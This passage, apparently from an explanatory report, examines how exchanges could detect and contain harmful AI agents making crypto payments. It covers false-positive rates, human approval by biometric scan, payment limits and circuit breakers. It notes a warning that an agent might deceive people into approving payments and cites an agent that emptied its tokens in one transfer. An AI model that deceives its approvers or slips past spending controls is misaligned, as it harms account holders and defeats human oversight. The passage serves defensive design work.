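To help find those agents, exchanges and wallet companies would watch for suspicious payments and for signs that a program controls an address. But harmful agents are presumably rare, so most warnings could be false. Suppose 1,000 of a million addresses belong to harmful agents, and a detection tool catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 harmful agents and 9,990 innocent users, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. An exchange that froze every flagged account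 would freeze more than ten innocent customers for each harmful agent it stopped.

A gentler response is to ask for human approval when a payment looks unusual. Marino and Juels suggest that stablecoin issuers and similar platforms could require a fingerprint or face scan through a phone app. A scan would show that a person was present, but not that they understood the payment. Marino and Juels also warn that an agent might deceive people into approving it.

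Allen and colleagues recommend combining limits that apply before a payment with circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it starts spending unusually fast. They don't think reputation scores are enough, because an agent gets a bad score only after it has done damage. A circuit breaker has a similar weakness if it reacts only after several payments. It could have interrupted a thief draining a wallet slowly, but Lobstar Wilde sent all its tokens in a single transfer, which only a limit on that payment would have stopped.
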